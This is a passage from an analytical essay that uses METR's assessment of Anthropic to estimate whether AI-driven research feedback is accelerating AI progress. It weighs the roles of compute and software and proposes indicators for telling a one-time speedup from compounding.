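The effect is harder to find outside the companies. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush studied public discoveries and found no clear acceleration in the records of algorithmic progress (their August study is listed in METR's *Notes*). This does not contradict the assessment of Anthropic, since the newest models were not public and much of the company's progress does not appear in such records. But it does mean the strongest evidence for acceleration comes from one company, which chose what the public could see.

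### Compute was still growing

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, one of the simplest explanations, did not cause the acceleration. Before METR's assessment, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in one benchmark result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that could not last.

The finding is compatible with growth in compute. Anthropic's compute bill almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If training compute grows at the same rate as before, it cannot explain a change in the pace of progress, but it still accounts for part of that pace.

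As a rough calculation, suppose that software and training compute each contributed half of Anthropic's progress before October 2025, as Davidson and Houlden assume for the whole field. If the old pace is set to 1, compute contributed 0.5. If compute still contributes 0.5, software contributes the rest of the new pace.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of software progress, compared with before | Overall pace if training compute stopped growing |
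|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of the alternative analyses) | 1.2 times | 0.6 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the 95% interval) | 2.0 times | 1.0 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 1.4 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 4.6 times | 2.3 |

On the main estimate, software progress has sped up by more than the headline figure because it accounts for the whole increase. Even if training compute stopped growing, the company would at first progress 1.4 times as fast as it did before, when compute was growing. This is good evidence that better research methods matter, and AI is probably the main reason for the speedup.

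But the last column covers only the immediate loss from freezing the size of training runs. On fixed hardware, the compute for experiments and for running AI assistants would also stop growing. METR's finding concerns only training compute. If Anthropic sped up its research partly by using much more compute to run agents, a company with a fixed stock of machines could do the same only by diverting machines from training, experiments or customers.

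Some of the measured software progress may also come from scale-dependent methods, which yield gains as long as training compute keeps growing, even if it grows no faster than before.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis. More importantly for fixed hardware, METR was studying a company whose compute was growing quickly. Such a company could have all the compute it needs for experiments and still run short within months if it stopped receiving new machines.

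### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration by feeding back into AI research. On a fixed compute budget, that would mean progress keeps speeding up without more people or machines.

We can use METR's figures to estimate roughly how strong the feedback has been, still assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress.

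- If efficiency used to grow 3-fold a year, or 1.6 doublings, and software progress has been 2.8 times as fast since October 2025, software doubled about 4.4 times over the year.
- If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, software progress without AI would have been about 1.4 times its old pace. AI roughly doubled that, to 2.8.
- One doubling of the pace over 4.4 doublings of software is about 0.24 for each. So each doubling of software made research about 18% faster.

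If β is about 1, as in the estimates that Chan and colleagues average, each doubling of software halves the pace of progress unless more research labour makes up for it. The feedback would have to be about 1 to offset this, and it was roughly a quarter of that. If β is 0.48, as estimated for Stockfish, the feedback was half as strong as needed. Progress over the past year therefore still depended on growing staff, growing compute or some other source of improvement.

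METR's uncertainty about the size of the acceleration has little effect on the estimated feedback, which is about 0.2 at either end of the 95% interval. Crediting AI with the entire acceleration raises it only to about a third. The estimate is more sensitive to β, which comes from other fields and older data, and to how well a benchmark index tracks the level of software.

There are two good reasons to think the feedback is stronger than this, or soon will be. The first is that new models take time to affect research. Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models behind the latest results between July and October, according to The Indian Express, so they had little time to affect the previous year's research. The calculation includes all of their improvement but little of the help they will give. If only the software gains from the first two-thirds of the year had time to affect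 research, and software improved evenly, the feedback would be about 0.35 instead of 0.24.

Automation also speeds up research most when few tasks are left to automate. Suppose AI does its share of research tasks almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Automating the first 10% of the work makes research 11% faster. Going from 80% to 90% makes it twice as fast, because people then have half as much left to do. A feedback loop that looks weak while AI assists people could therefore become much stronger once people do only a few of the tasks.

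Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by helping people, not by working alone. METR understands that AI cannot yet make very important contributions by itself to the central parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly close by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

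Even if AI research were fully automated, progress would accelerate only if r, adjusted for fixed experiment compute, were above 1. METR's assessment adds little to the estimates of r, because a year of faster progress does not show how quickly improvements are getting harder to find. It does make the claim that AI tools give researchers no real help much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of rapid acceleration seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

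### Telling a single step from compounding

A pace that has doubled once could have stepped up in late 2025 and stayed there, or it could have risen all year. If it jumped to 1.9 times its earlier level at the start of the year and stayed there, its average over the year would be 1.9. If it rose exponentially from 1, it would have to reach about 3.2 by the end of the year to give the same average. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a single jump, which would not count as compounding, from a continuing rise, which would be alarming.

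Progress in publicly released models looks more like a one-time change than continuing acceleration. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data on four capability metrics and compared how well each predicted results it had held back. Three of the metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Two straight lines with a change of slope between them predicted the results better than a hyperbolic curve did, as one would expect if a new kind of model raised the pace once.

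The coming year should be more informative than the last. The table shows how much progress Anthropic would make after October 2026 on three paths that all start at twice the old pace. Progress is measured in years at the old pace.

| Path | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace halves every year | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| The pace stays the same | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
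| The pace doubles every year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

After six months, the three paths would be too close to tell apart with an index this noisy. After a year, continued doubling would be just about distinguishable from a constant pace, since METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The difference would be obvious after two years, but by then the fastest path would have produced almost nine years of progress, so the warning would be of limited use.

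A rising index would still not show compounding on fixed hardware, because compute would be rising too. The data METR saw on Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning would be more useful. Anthropic could use it to calculate how long each doubling of efficiency took for a training run of constant size. Shrinking intervals would be much better evidence of compounding than a rising index. If the intervals stayed constant while the index rose, that would suggest the extra progress came from larger runs or from methods that need them.

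The compute used by AI research agents also needs tracking. If the pace of research doubles again while that compute stays the same, better software must have made the agents more productive, as the loop requires. If the compute has grown tenfold, the company may simply have bought more of the same help. The number of human researchers needs the same check.

To test whether AI's help with research is growing, a company could give some teams its newest model and similar teams the previous one, with equal compute for experiments, and compare their progress. If each new model adds a larger proportional gain than the last and takes no longer to develop, the feedback is strengthening. If the gains shrink, the speed-up is probably levelling off, even if employees keep reporting higher productivity in polls.

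Todd suggests the rental price of chips as a sign that people outside the companies can observe. If algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, each chip can do more valuable work, so its rental price should rise. He thought prices might already be trending upwards. But growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices, so a rise can at most support other evidence. A long fall would be somewhat more informative, because it is hard to reconcile with software that makes every existing chip rapidly more useful.
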